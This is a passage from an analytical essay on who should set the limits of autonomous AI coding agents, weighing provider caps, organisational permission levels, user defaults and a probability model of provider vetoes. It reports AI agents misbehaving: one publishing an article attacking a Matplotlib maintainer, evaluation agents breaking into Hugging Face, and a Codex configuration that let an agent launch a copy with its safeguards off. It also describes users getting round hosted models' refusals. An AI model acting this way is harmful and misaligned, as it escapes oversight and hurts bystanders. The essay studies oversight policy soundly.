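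Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, go further and propose tiers for all AI systems. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone can use its deliberately limited models anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations can use, and which keep a full record of who did what. Each system gets a rating from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest of the four ratings decides the tier:

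T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

The autonomy rating runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment. A level 3 system works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. Toh and Jain say that levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even when its capability would put it in Tier 2.

An agent that works through the night and posts its results to strangers' projects seems to be at level 3. On a strict reading, a hobbyist couldn't have it at all. This would be a large change, since the identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic depend little on autonomy. It would also be awkward to apply, because Toh and Jain assign a tier to a system, but a coding agent's autonomy often depends on a setting. The same agent in Manual mode would be at level 1 or 2.

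They also limit how widely anyone may offer a system. If X is the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous download, then

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S),

where the ceiling B never rises as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. One way to set B is to find the widest access at which the expected harm stays within a regulator's tolerance. Toh and Jain give no numbers for any of these functions, so the formula expresses a principle and can't yet settle a particular case.

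Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. Their proposal relies on hosted models because the host can monitor, slow down, repair or withdraw them, but it gives the host's judgement no special weight. It therefore supports only part of the case for letting providers set the limits. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the strongest models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They also expect some models to leak and some developers to publish theirs anyway.

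Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access gives developers too much power. He replied that governments could set rules for developers to enforce, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume. He drew on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to distinguish the freedom to use a technology as one likes from power over how other people use it. Publishing a model gives everyone only the freedom. This is a good reply in a case like Scott Shambaugh's, because the freedom to run his own agent would not have stopped the one that attacked him.

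The argument still depends on providers using their position for the public's benefit, or on someone else making them do so. Shevlane himself mentions the worry that developers have a commercial interest in selling AI services. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Anthropic's researchers used Fable and Mythos to automate much of their own work on new AI models, while safeguards in Fable prevented outsiders from doing the same. DeepLearning.AI's *Open platforms beat power plays* accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. A provider could have honest safety reasons for such a restriction, since faster AI research carries risks. But the restriction helps Anthropic's business whatever the motive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or commercial advantage came first.

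With autonomy, the conflict of interest probably pushes providers the other way, toward limits that are too loose. Providers sell usage, and an agent that works all night generates far more of it than one that waits for a person to approve each step. Competition for customers strengthens this commercial incentive.

### Users and the organisations that deploy agents should decide

A provider knows a little about many customers, but each customer knows its own workplace far better. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil for deciding how much autonomy an agent should have. They rate what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask first.

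| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when someone calls it | Carry out one small task at a time ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend, while people act ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit the damage ("eyes on") |
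| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make decisions within a policy that people set in advance ("mind off") |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of permission it could have. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the team has to redesign the system.

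ExxonMobil has used the method on two agents. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can work at level 4, but an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that depend on the data, so the company allows it only level 3 and a person approves the consequential repairs. The other agent helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can work at level 3 but has permission only for level 2, so it only advises the people who act. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well, and an engineer often needs experience to see that the advice is wrong.

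A provider would find it hard to set one limit that suits all its customers. Zheng and colleagues point out that a person can usually reverse a coding agent's changes in a version-controlled project, but not an agent's commands to a chemical plant. The same model could power both agents, so a single limit would probably be too strict for the code or too loose for the plant. A company that sets its own limits can also raise or lower an agent's permission as it gains experience, without waiting for the provider to change its policy.

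Zheng and colleagues also argue that an organisation shouldn't give an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. If a provider sets the limit instead, a customer may assume that whatever the software allows is safe.

In both examples the company chose less autonomy than the technology allowed, which is weak evidence that delegators don't always grant agents as much autonomy as they can. ExxonMobil staff chose the examples and reported no comparison of results at different levels of permission. The company also has trained risk advisers and a review process that it had used for two years, while the anonymous operator in the Matplotlib case seems to have had neither. Much of the damage in ExxonMobil's examples would fall on the company or its staff, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. The argument from responsibility is much weaker when the harm falls on a stranger and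 nobody can identify the delegator.

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, defends acting alone on broader grounds. People who want to try something new already face obstacles, including the urge to conform, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. A general rule of deferring to the group would add another. Hornbein lists Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed nineteenth-century doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, among those who did great good by acting alone. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for extra caution, but argues that people already understand the dangers there and that anyone who wants to prevent an action should point to a specific harm.

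Some provider limits, such as the soft denial of force pushes in Claude Code, pass that test. A general limit on how long an agent may run unattended would be less likely to pass.

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this history, writing in the 2016 paper that it isn't clear their principle of conformity would have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept it secret.

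"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies to the objection that people acting alone have often done good. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. A vote that included the public might have supported Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. And even if acting alone has done good on balance, that may be because other pressures held people back too much. Fear of the Church made scholars too cautious, but scientists today win prizes for originality, so the curse may now do more damage in science than it did then.

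Hornbein, like Bostrom and colleagues, thinks that the value of restraint depends on how much restraint already exists. For AI agents there seems to be rather little. Nobody punishes a developer for switching to auto mode. Claude Code offers the switch inside its permission prompts, and the agent can then work through the night for the developer. Hornbein's general argument therefore supports users of agents less well than it supports dissident scientists.

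Hornbein's historical examples also need care. One is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov used his own judgement, but his case is a better argument for having a person check a machine's output before anyone acts on it than for removing that person. One commenter on the essay observed that Galileo and Ellsberg differed from the authorities over values, while the model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Another thought that acting alone might be good on the whole until a technology with irreversible effects arrived.

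*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, argues that rational users could solve the problem without any provider's veto if each treated the others' inaction as evidence against acting. This is much like the correction that Bostrom and colleagues borrow from auctions. The reasoning is sound, but few people who leave an agent running are likely to reason this way, and the argument fits less well when each agent does separate damage.

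The most concrete evidence for this view is a case in which providers blocked a legitimate use by mistake. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company used its own AI agents to analyse the attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

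The intruders turned out to be agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation. The providers' safeguards had therefore hindered the victim of an attack by a provider's own agents.

Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, drew a narrower lesson in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Kelley objected to the lack of a verified way for incident responders to get past safeguards, not to the safeguards themselves. OpenAI had been verifying cybersecurity defenders since February, but a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait long for approval. Kelley recommended keeping a vetted, self-hosted model as a backup. The case therefore supports faster verification as well as more control for users. It also shows that a wrong refusal can do significant harm, and that most of the harm doesn't fall on the provider.

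### Limits at the model are the wrong place to rely on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see failures like the one at Hugging Face as inherent in the approach. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that whether an act is harmful depends on its context, which a model often doesn't know.

Their example is phishing, in which a criminal uses a deceptive message to steal someone's password. The criminal might use AI to search social media, pick out employees who have shared personal details, and write each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A model that receives only the request for an email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the plan exists only in the criminal's own software. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*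 (2026) makes a related point about the harness, the software around a model. The harness is usually ordinary code, but it determines which tools the model gets and what people can use the model for.

A provider could help the model judge better by giving it more information about the user, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this breaks a basic rule of computer security, which is to give each part of a system only the access it needs. An attacker who compromised the model could steal all the information it held. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off when it withheld the results of an agent's actions from auto mode's classifier.

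Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be "downstream", close to where the harm would happen. Against phishing, these include email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. Against biological weapons, they include checks by the companies that sell dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards in models discourage casual misuse, but they object to making them the primary defence.

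They call the alternatives "nonproliferation" and "resilience". Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI and tends to put control as high up as possible, with governments or model developers. Resilience is the capacity to deal with harm when it occurs, and it usually puts control as low as possible, with the organisations that deploy AI and the people who use it. One of their examples of nonproliferation is a model that makes safety decisions by a central policy because its developer doesn't trust users to make them. Auto mode is fairly close to this, though users can rewrite most of its rules.

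Central control also creates single points of failure. If many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Similarly, if one classifier reviews actions for a large share of a provider's customers, a blind spot in it would be present in every session it reviews, whereas different users make different mistakes.

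In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction can delay wide access to a capability by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that find flaws in other software by feeding it unusual inputs. Fuzzers have for years done this at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

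Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes can be painful. In the early years of internet attacks, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at risk, and they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling resilience the most neglected defence and expected highly capable models to remain widely available. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models away from bad actors could divert money and political attention from fixing vulnerable systems.

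Companies that build or depend on open-weight models make a similar case, with commercial motives as well. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Microsoft whose signatories include Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that depending on a few of them makes each one a single point of failure. With open weights, customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid relying on one supplier, while many independent researchers look for faults. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. OpenAI and Google also signed, so a company can support open weights in general while restricting access to its own strongest models.

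In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian speaks for the people who have to repair vulnerable software. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and supports open-source AI. He wrote after Anthropic withdrew both models in June 2026 in response to a government order. He argues that openness favours defenders because they outnumber attackers and are better coordinated. The Firefox team had early access to Mythos Preview and in a single release fixed 271 bugs that the model had found.

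Krikorian also reports that by late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97, about 6%. Krikorian concludes that there are too few people to sort and repair the flaws. If so, better tools for finding flaws won't protect anyone until there are more people to fix them, and attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime. Firefox also got its head start through the kind of selective early access that the first view recommends.

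Resilience depends on someone downstream who can stop the harm and has a reason to pay for stopping it. This is often true of email fraud, since companies buy filters to protect themselves. In the Matplotlib case, Shambaugh reviewed the agent's code and rejected it, but there was no similar check on the article about him.

Armstrong gives the older example of leaded petrol. In the 1920s, governments had no effective way to detect and regulate pollution, so they didn't prevent the damage the petrol did. Armstrong concludes that its inventor should have been much more careful. By the same reasoning, whoever launches an agent, and the provider that supplies it, should be more careful where later checks don't yet exist.

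Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their proposals, such as promoting open models, would make any superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend these measures cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course. Their position depends on AI remaining a "normal" technology, one that institutions have time to adapt to. They also acknowledge that governments have so far done little to build resilience, which is perhaps the most serious practical objection to relying on it.

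### The facts on which the views depend

Part of the disagreement is about values, though several of the disputed points are factual. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who is more afraid of a catastrophe will give that principle less weight, and evidence about coding agents won't change their mind.

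One question is who decides an agent's limits now. The second view, which would leave the decision to users, assumes that they weigh the risks of what they delegate. If most users instead keep the default settings and approve prompts without reading them, providers already make much of the decision.

If providers hold a veto, its value depends on how many providers there are and how similarly they think. A single provider could stop an action outright. If there are several, a user refused by one can try another, so the most permissive firm may set the limit for everyone. The first view depends on a large fall in the number of independent deciders, while the others are only slightly weaker without one.

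Whoever holds a veto also needs good judgement. Providers have evidence from a huge number of sessions, and ExxonMobil knows what happens when someone puts the wrong equipment down a well, but neither advantage proves that its holder makes fewer mistakes. Finding out would require comparing how providers and users judge the same actions, and counting the harmful ones each allows and the useful ones each blocks.

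The effect of providers' limits also depends on how much agent use they reach. Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model when hosted ones refused to help. If careless users can switch as easily, limits mainly burden the people who obey them. If switching takes skill or money, or means accepting a much worse agent, limits may still prevent a good deal of harm, though they do least to stop the most determined users.

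The last question is who can correct a provider that sets a limit badly. Shevlane relies on governments or independent bodies to do this, as do Toh and Jain, so their case is much weaker if nobody outside the company has the information and authority to step in. Krikorian objects that the authority behind the June order existed without any rules for using it. He wanted a published threshold, written reasons, a way to appeal and an independent check.

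## Who decides in practice: how users treat prompts and defaults

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve most of what the agent did. According to Anthropic's data, many users had found ways to reduce the approval prompts, and users approved almost all of the prompts that did appear.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The earliest large body of evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but in the API data it can examine only single actions by thousands of customers' agents, which it can't reliably link into sessions. The approval figures come from Claude Code, so they mostly describe software work, and they cover only people who signed up after 19 September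 2025.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full auto-approval, meaning no manual approvals at all, in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. People with around ten sessions broke in on the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and its stopping.)

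People who trust the agent more also stop it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that approving and interrupting are two ways of supervising. A beginner in Manual mode can refuse a command at the prompt, before it runs, and so has little need to interrupt, while someone who has turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching.

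That is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Interrupting also offers no protection when nobody is watching the agent, such as when it works overnight.

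The increase from 20% to 40% probably also overstates how much experience changes any one person. An account opened after 19 September had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time of the study, and people who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic adds that new users began in Manual mode, so part of the increase may come from people switching to a setup they had always wanted, a choice the default only delayed.

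The API data show a similar pattern. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### What the approval figures show

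When Anthropic announced the new default in August 2026, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it had reported in March. It hasn't explained the difference. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have been making more sensible requests, or the sample may simply have changed.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. OpenAI's auto-review, which examines every request it receives, approves about 99%, according to Trębacz and colleagues. In a controlled test that Anthropic commissioned, most paid testers approved a dangerous command, which is better evidence of reflexive approval.

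Before a large job, a developer can ask Claude Code to study the project and write a plan without editing any code. Users reject 39% of these plans but 3% of permission requests. A plan comes once per task and describes the work in ordinary language, so a developer can compare it with what they want. A permission prompt may show a long shell command, and another prompt soon follows.

Still, many rejected plans may be requests for a revision, such as using a different database, rather than refusals on safety grounds. According to Anthropic, the alternative to approving a plan in Claude Code's menu is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. People who ask for a plan have also shown that they want to review one. The first option on the same menu approves the plan and switches to auto mode, so a developer can study the plan closely and then hand over approval of every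 command that carries it out.

Users may have less influence over even the large decisions than it appears. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' existing preferences can't explain this result. The trial was small, and deferring does little harm when several answers are reasonable. But it suggests that a person can approve every important choice and still leave most of them to the agent.

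The remaining figures concern permissions that people grant in advance. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both people who never see a prompt and people who clicked once to stop repeated questions about running tests. It does show that a majority had at some point chosen not to be asked again about something.

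By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python command. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all users had a very broad one.

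Either way, many of them may not have realised how much they were allowing. A rule allowing Python commands looks limited, but a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues found that even inside OpenAI, which builds Codex, a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off.

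The clearest sign that users choose deliberately is that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which is not the default. However, the figure is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. Developers can also save bypass mode as their starting mode, so one choice can account for many sessions. Some of these sessions presumably ran in the isolated environments that Anthropic recommends, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

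### How far research on defaults carries over

Defaults have a large effect on people's choices in many other settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared how often people took an option when they had to select it and when it was preselected. Preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

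Results varied widely around the average. In 46 of the 58 cases the default clearly worked, in ten there was no clear effect, and in two it backfired. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives the well-known example of a retirement plan that 86% of new employees joined when it was the default and 50% when it wasn't, but it also notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

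Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why some defaults have stronger effects than others. People may take a default as advice from whoever set it (endorsement), treat it as something they already have and don't want to give up (endowment), or keep it because changing it takes effort (ease). Defaults that drew on endorsement or endowment had stronger effects. Ease made no detectable difference, although few studies varied how hard it was to opt out. These results are rough because two raters judged which explanations applied from descriptions of each study.

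Some of this evidence suggests that most people who start in auto mode would stay in it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger default effects in consumer choices, and Anthropic endorsed auto mode emphatically, publishing safety tests alongside the change. Users can leave auto mode with one keystroke, but that may matter less than one would expect. Endowment probably has less effect on people who were used to Manual mode, though new users have nothing to compare auto mode with.

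An employee can ignore a pension for years, but Manual mode interrupts a developer for approval every few minutes, a difference these studies don't capture. The interruptions are probably why so many people overrode that default. Auto mode doesn't interrupt them in this way, so someone who would rather approve each command may not think about the setting until something goes wrong. Users are therefore likely to keep a permissive default more often than they kept the cautious one, although only data on who stays in Auto mode can confirm this.

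Even a default of average strength would do little against the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, one person in 740 would misjudge a very harmful act, so a thousand people acting freely gave a 74% chance that somebody would go ahead. If a cautious default kept 270 of them from letting agents run unsupervised, the chance would fall only to 63%. The real fall would probably be smaller, because the people who bother to change a setting tend to be the keenest. A default does more to reduce harms that add up, such as a thousand small messes in other people's projects, where 27% fewer careless delegators means roughly 27% less damage.

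Providers could also set no default and make each user choose. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ-donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to pick without a default. The last group's answers better reflect what people want when they think about it. Anthropic asked many users who had already saved another starting mode to choose, but those who had never saved one, whom the change affected most, got a notice instead.

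Jeroen Vonk, a developer, moved all of his work to auto mode in June, before it became the default. Vonk (2026) wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that this decision had been his own responsibility, whereas a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

### A default that extends autonomy

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many users stayed in auto mode after 14 August. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, that across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

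The article appeared on 7 August, a week before the default changed, so its figure mostly describes people who had turned auto mode on themselves and who may have had longer jobs to give it. The figure also seems to count the agent's pauses for permission as interruptions, and removing most of those pauses lengthens the time between interruptions almost automatically. The figure is good evidence that agents in auto mode run much longer without a person, but it can't show whether people who received auto mode by default wanted that.

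Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without pausing to ask clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's request depends on it. In the February study, Anthropic had treated such questions as an important form of oversight. Claude asked them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

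The same study helps explain why Anthropic wanted agents to run for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them, and it advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action. Six months later, it changed the default to allow more autonomy.

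The effect depended on what people had been doing before. The new default removed a check for developers who read each command carefully but had never saved a starting mode. Anthropic had written in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action with care. The default added a check for developers with a blanket Python rule, because auto mode ignores such rules. Developers who had saved bypass mode could keep it, so the change had the least effect on the people who had already granted the most autonomy. Those people matter most in Bostrom and colleagues' model.

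Anthropic's own staff show where this may lead. Employees told the developer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. Because auto mode is the default inside the company, its wide use isn't independent evidence that they prefer it. But going back to approving each command would now be very hard. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a company study in which, by August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. Interactive sessions still spent about 80% of their time waiting for someone to answer. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week.

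OpenAI has published fewer comparable figures, and the best of them describe its own employees. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that Codex sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often under auto-review than with manual approval. In their example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which refused seven. Only three ended with a question to the user. Auto-review already accounted for most of the tokens (units of text) that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. Since manual approval was the default in the released product, this suggests that people readily hand over approvals when they can, though a few long jobs can use a large share of tokens.

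According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, the number of active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, while requests for tasks of eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold. If both are simple counts, such requests per user roughly doubled. The figures don't show how closely anyone supervised the work, and some customers may not know what is reviewing it. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reported that auto-review accounted for far more of its turns than the models it had chosen, and asked what triggered auto-review and whether it could be disabled.

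### Administrators decide for thousands of organisations

For many people at work, their employer makes the final choice. Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An owner of a company's Claude account can send such settings to every developer from Anthropic's admin console. One sample file in Anthropic's documentation makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules employees have written for themselves, which would cancel the broad Python rules in one step. Codex has a similar file, and PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* offers a template for it.

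Letting one administrator decide for a whole company works like Bostrom and colleagues' tallest-decides rule, which gives one member of a group the decision. If 550 employees could each carry out an act that one person in 740 misjudges, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 52%. If a single administrator decides for all of them, the chance is about 0.1%, but a wrong decision can affect all 550 employees.

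Across the economy the gain is much smaller, because there are thousands of administrators. Under the same assumptions, if 3,000 companies each decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 98%. Administrators may well be more careful than the average employee, since they are accountable for the results and can consult security staff. But thousands of independent decision-makers are still far too many for the rarest and worst acts. Hobbyists usually have no administrator.

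Organisations fit the limits to the work better than either a provider or a lone user does. In Vorwerck's article, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. At Garner, the platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, configured auto mode not to approve actions that communicate with other people, such as emails and Slack messages. A similar rule that also covered blog posts could have held back the article about Scott Shambaugh. Anthropic selected these customers to promote auto mode, so their examples show what a careful organisation can do but are weak evidence of common practice.

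Defaults affect administrators as well as developers, and auto mode is not the only example. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a new version of projects, which lets people hand Claude a stream of related work, will start turning on for eligible Team organisations on 9 December 2026 unless an owner selects "Keep disabled". An owner who misses the announcement will accept the default through inaction, as does a developer who never opens the settings.

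## How much the curse shrinks when a few firms hold a veto

Far fewer firms run the leading AI models than there are company administrators, and a cap gives each firm a veto over its own customers. Bostrom and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much this shrinks the curse.

The calculation here extends the model to providers and is only an illustration. Its inputs are simple round numbers, not measurements, and it makes these assumptions:

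- As in the earlier worked examples, an act has the same true value V* whoever carries it out, and every user and provider estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error (mean zero, standard deviation 1).
- Users want to act, and providers allow the act, whenever their own estimate is above zero.
- Each provider makes one decision about this kind of act and applies it to all its customers.
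- There are a million users.

### Two keys

Under a cap, a user can act only if the user wants to and the provider allows it. For a harmful act with V* = −1, the user and the provider each misjudge it with probability 0.16, so the chance that one particular user and one particular provider both get it wrong is 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.5%.

With a million users, the first key gives no protection, because about 160,000 of them will misjudge the act and somebody will always be ready to go ahead. The outcome then depends on the provider alone, just as it depends on one person under the tallest-decides rule. A single provider wrongly allows the act with probability 0.16.

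If users can switch freely among five providers, the chance that at least one provider allows the act is 0.58, the same as the chance that at least one of five private individuals would act with no provider above them. This holds even if nobody switches, because if each provider has 200,000 customers, some customers of the most permissive one will already want to act. Switching mainly affects how many people act.

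Providers may judge better than their customers do. If their errors are half as large, the chance that at least one of the five allows the act falls from 0.58 to 0.11. The five would need errors about 45% smaller than an ordinary person's to be as safe together as that person deciding alone.

Providers could also agree on a common standard, which would make several vetoes work more like one. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from scientific publishing, where an author rejected by one journal can usually try another. In the early 2000s, after the publication of two studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information.

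### Users beyond the caps

The calculation so far assumes that every user is subject to some provider's cap. Leakage is agent use that no cap reaches, for example because someone runs a model on their own computer. Suppose L users are in this position. Let p be the chance that one user misjudges the act and q the chance that at least one provider wrongly allows it. With so many users, the chance that somebody acts is approximately

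P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^L.

The act stays undone only if every provider refuses it and all L uncapped users decide against it.

If an act is much worse, with V* = −3, about one user in 740 misjudges it, so p is 0.00135. With five providers, q is 0.0067. The last column of the table gives the average number of people who would carry out the act if each could do so separately.

| Users beyond the caps | Chance that at least one person acts | Average number of harmful acts |
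|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 9 |
| 100 | 13% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 10 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 22 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 143 |
| Everyone (no caps) | over 99.9% | 1,350 |

If no user escapes the caps, the act goes from almost certain to less than 1% likely. But if 1,000 users (0.1% of the total) are uncapped, it is more likely than not, and with 10,000 it is almost certain again.

Better judgement by the providers can't reduce the risk from users beyond the caps. If the providers' errors were half as large, the chance that any of the five would allow an act this bad would be about one in 200 million, but with 1,000 users beyond the caps, the chance that somebody acts would still be 74%.

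The table also assumes that the uncapped users are a random sample. They probably aren't, because the people a provider refuses have the most reason to look for a way around its caps. If people who want to carry out the act are ten times as likely as others to be uncapped, 1,000 uncapped users do about as much damage as 10,000 random ones.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case of this kind. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed the secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism themselves and published it. The four governments' agreement did not prevent publication, because none of them had a veto over the magazine.

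### Harms that add up

Leaving 10,000 users uncapped makes the caps almost useless against an act that only has to happen once, but this leakage matters much less when each act does separate damage. In that case, the caps cut the average number of users who carry out the act from about 1,350 of the million to about 22, or by roughly 98%.

If an act only has to happen once, one remaining person who will do it is enough. Cumulative damage depends on how many such people remain, so if 1% of users escape the caps, they do about 1% of the original damage.

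The damage from careless coding agents is mostly cumulative. A volunteer who maintains a software library is better off with two bad contributions a month than with a hundred, even if nobody can stop those two. Imperfect caps could therefore have prevented many cases like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, though not necessarily all. Some harms appear only when there are enough bad contributions. A few hundred may make the volunteer give up the project, even though a few may take only an hour to handle.

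Switching also matters more here. Watertight caps leave an average of about two harmful acts if users stay with their current provider, but nine if everyone can switch to whichever provider allows the act.

The outcomes behind these averages vary widely. With watertight caps and free switching, there is a 99.3% chance that nobody acts and a 0.7% chance that about 1,350 people do. Caps make the harm rarer, but when a provider wrongly allows the action, all the customers who want to act can do so.

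### What vetoes cost

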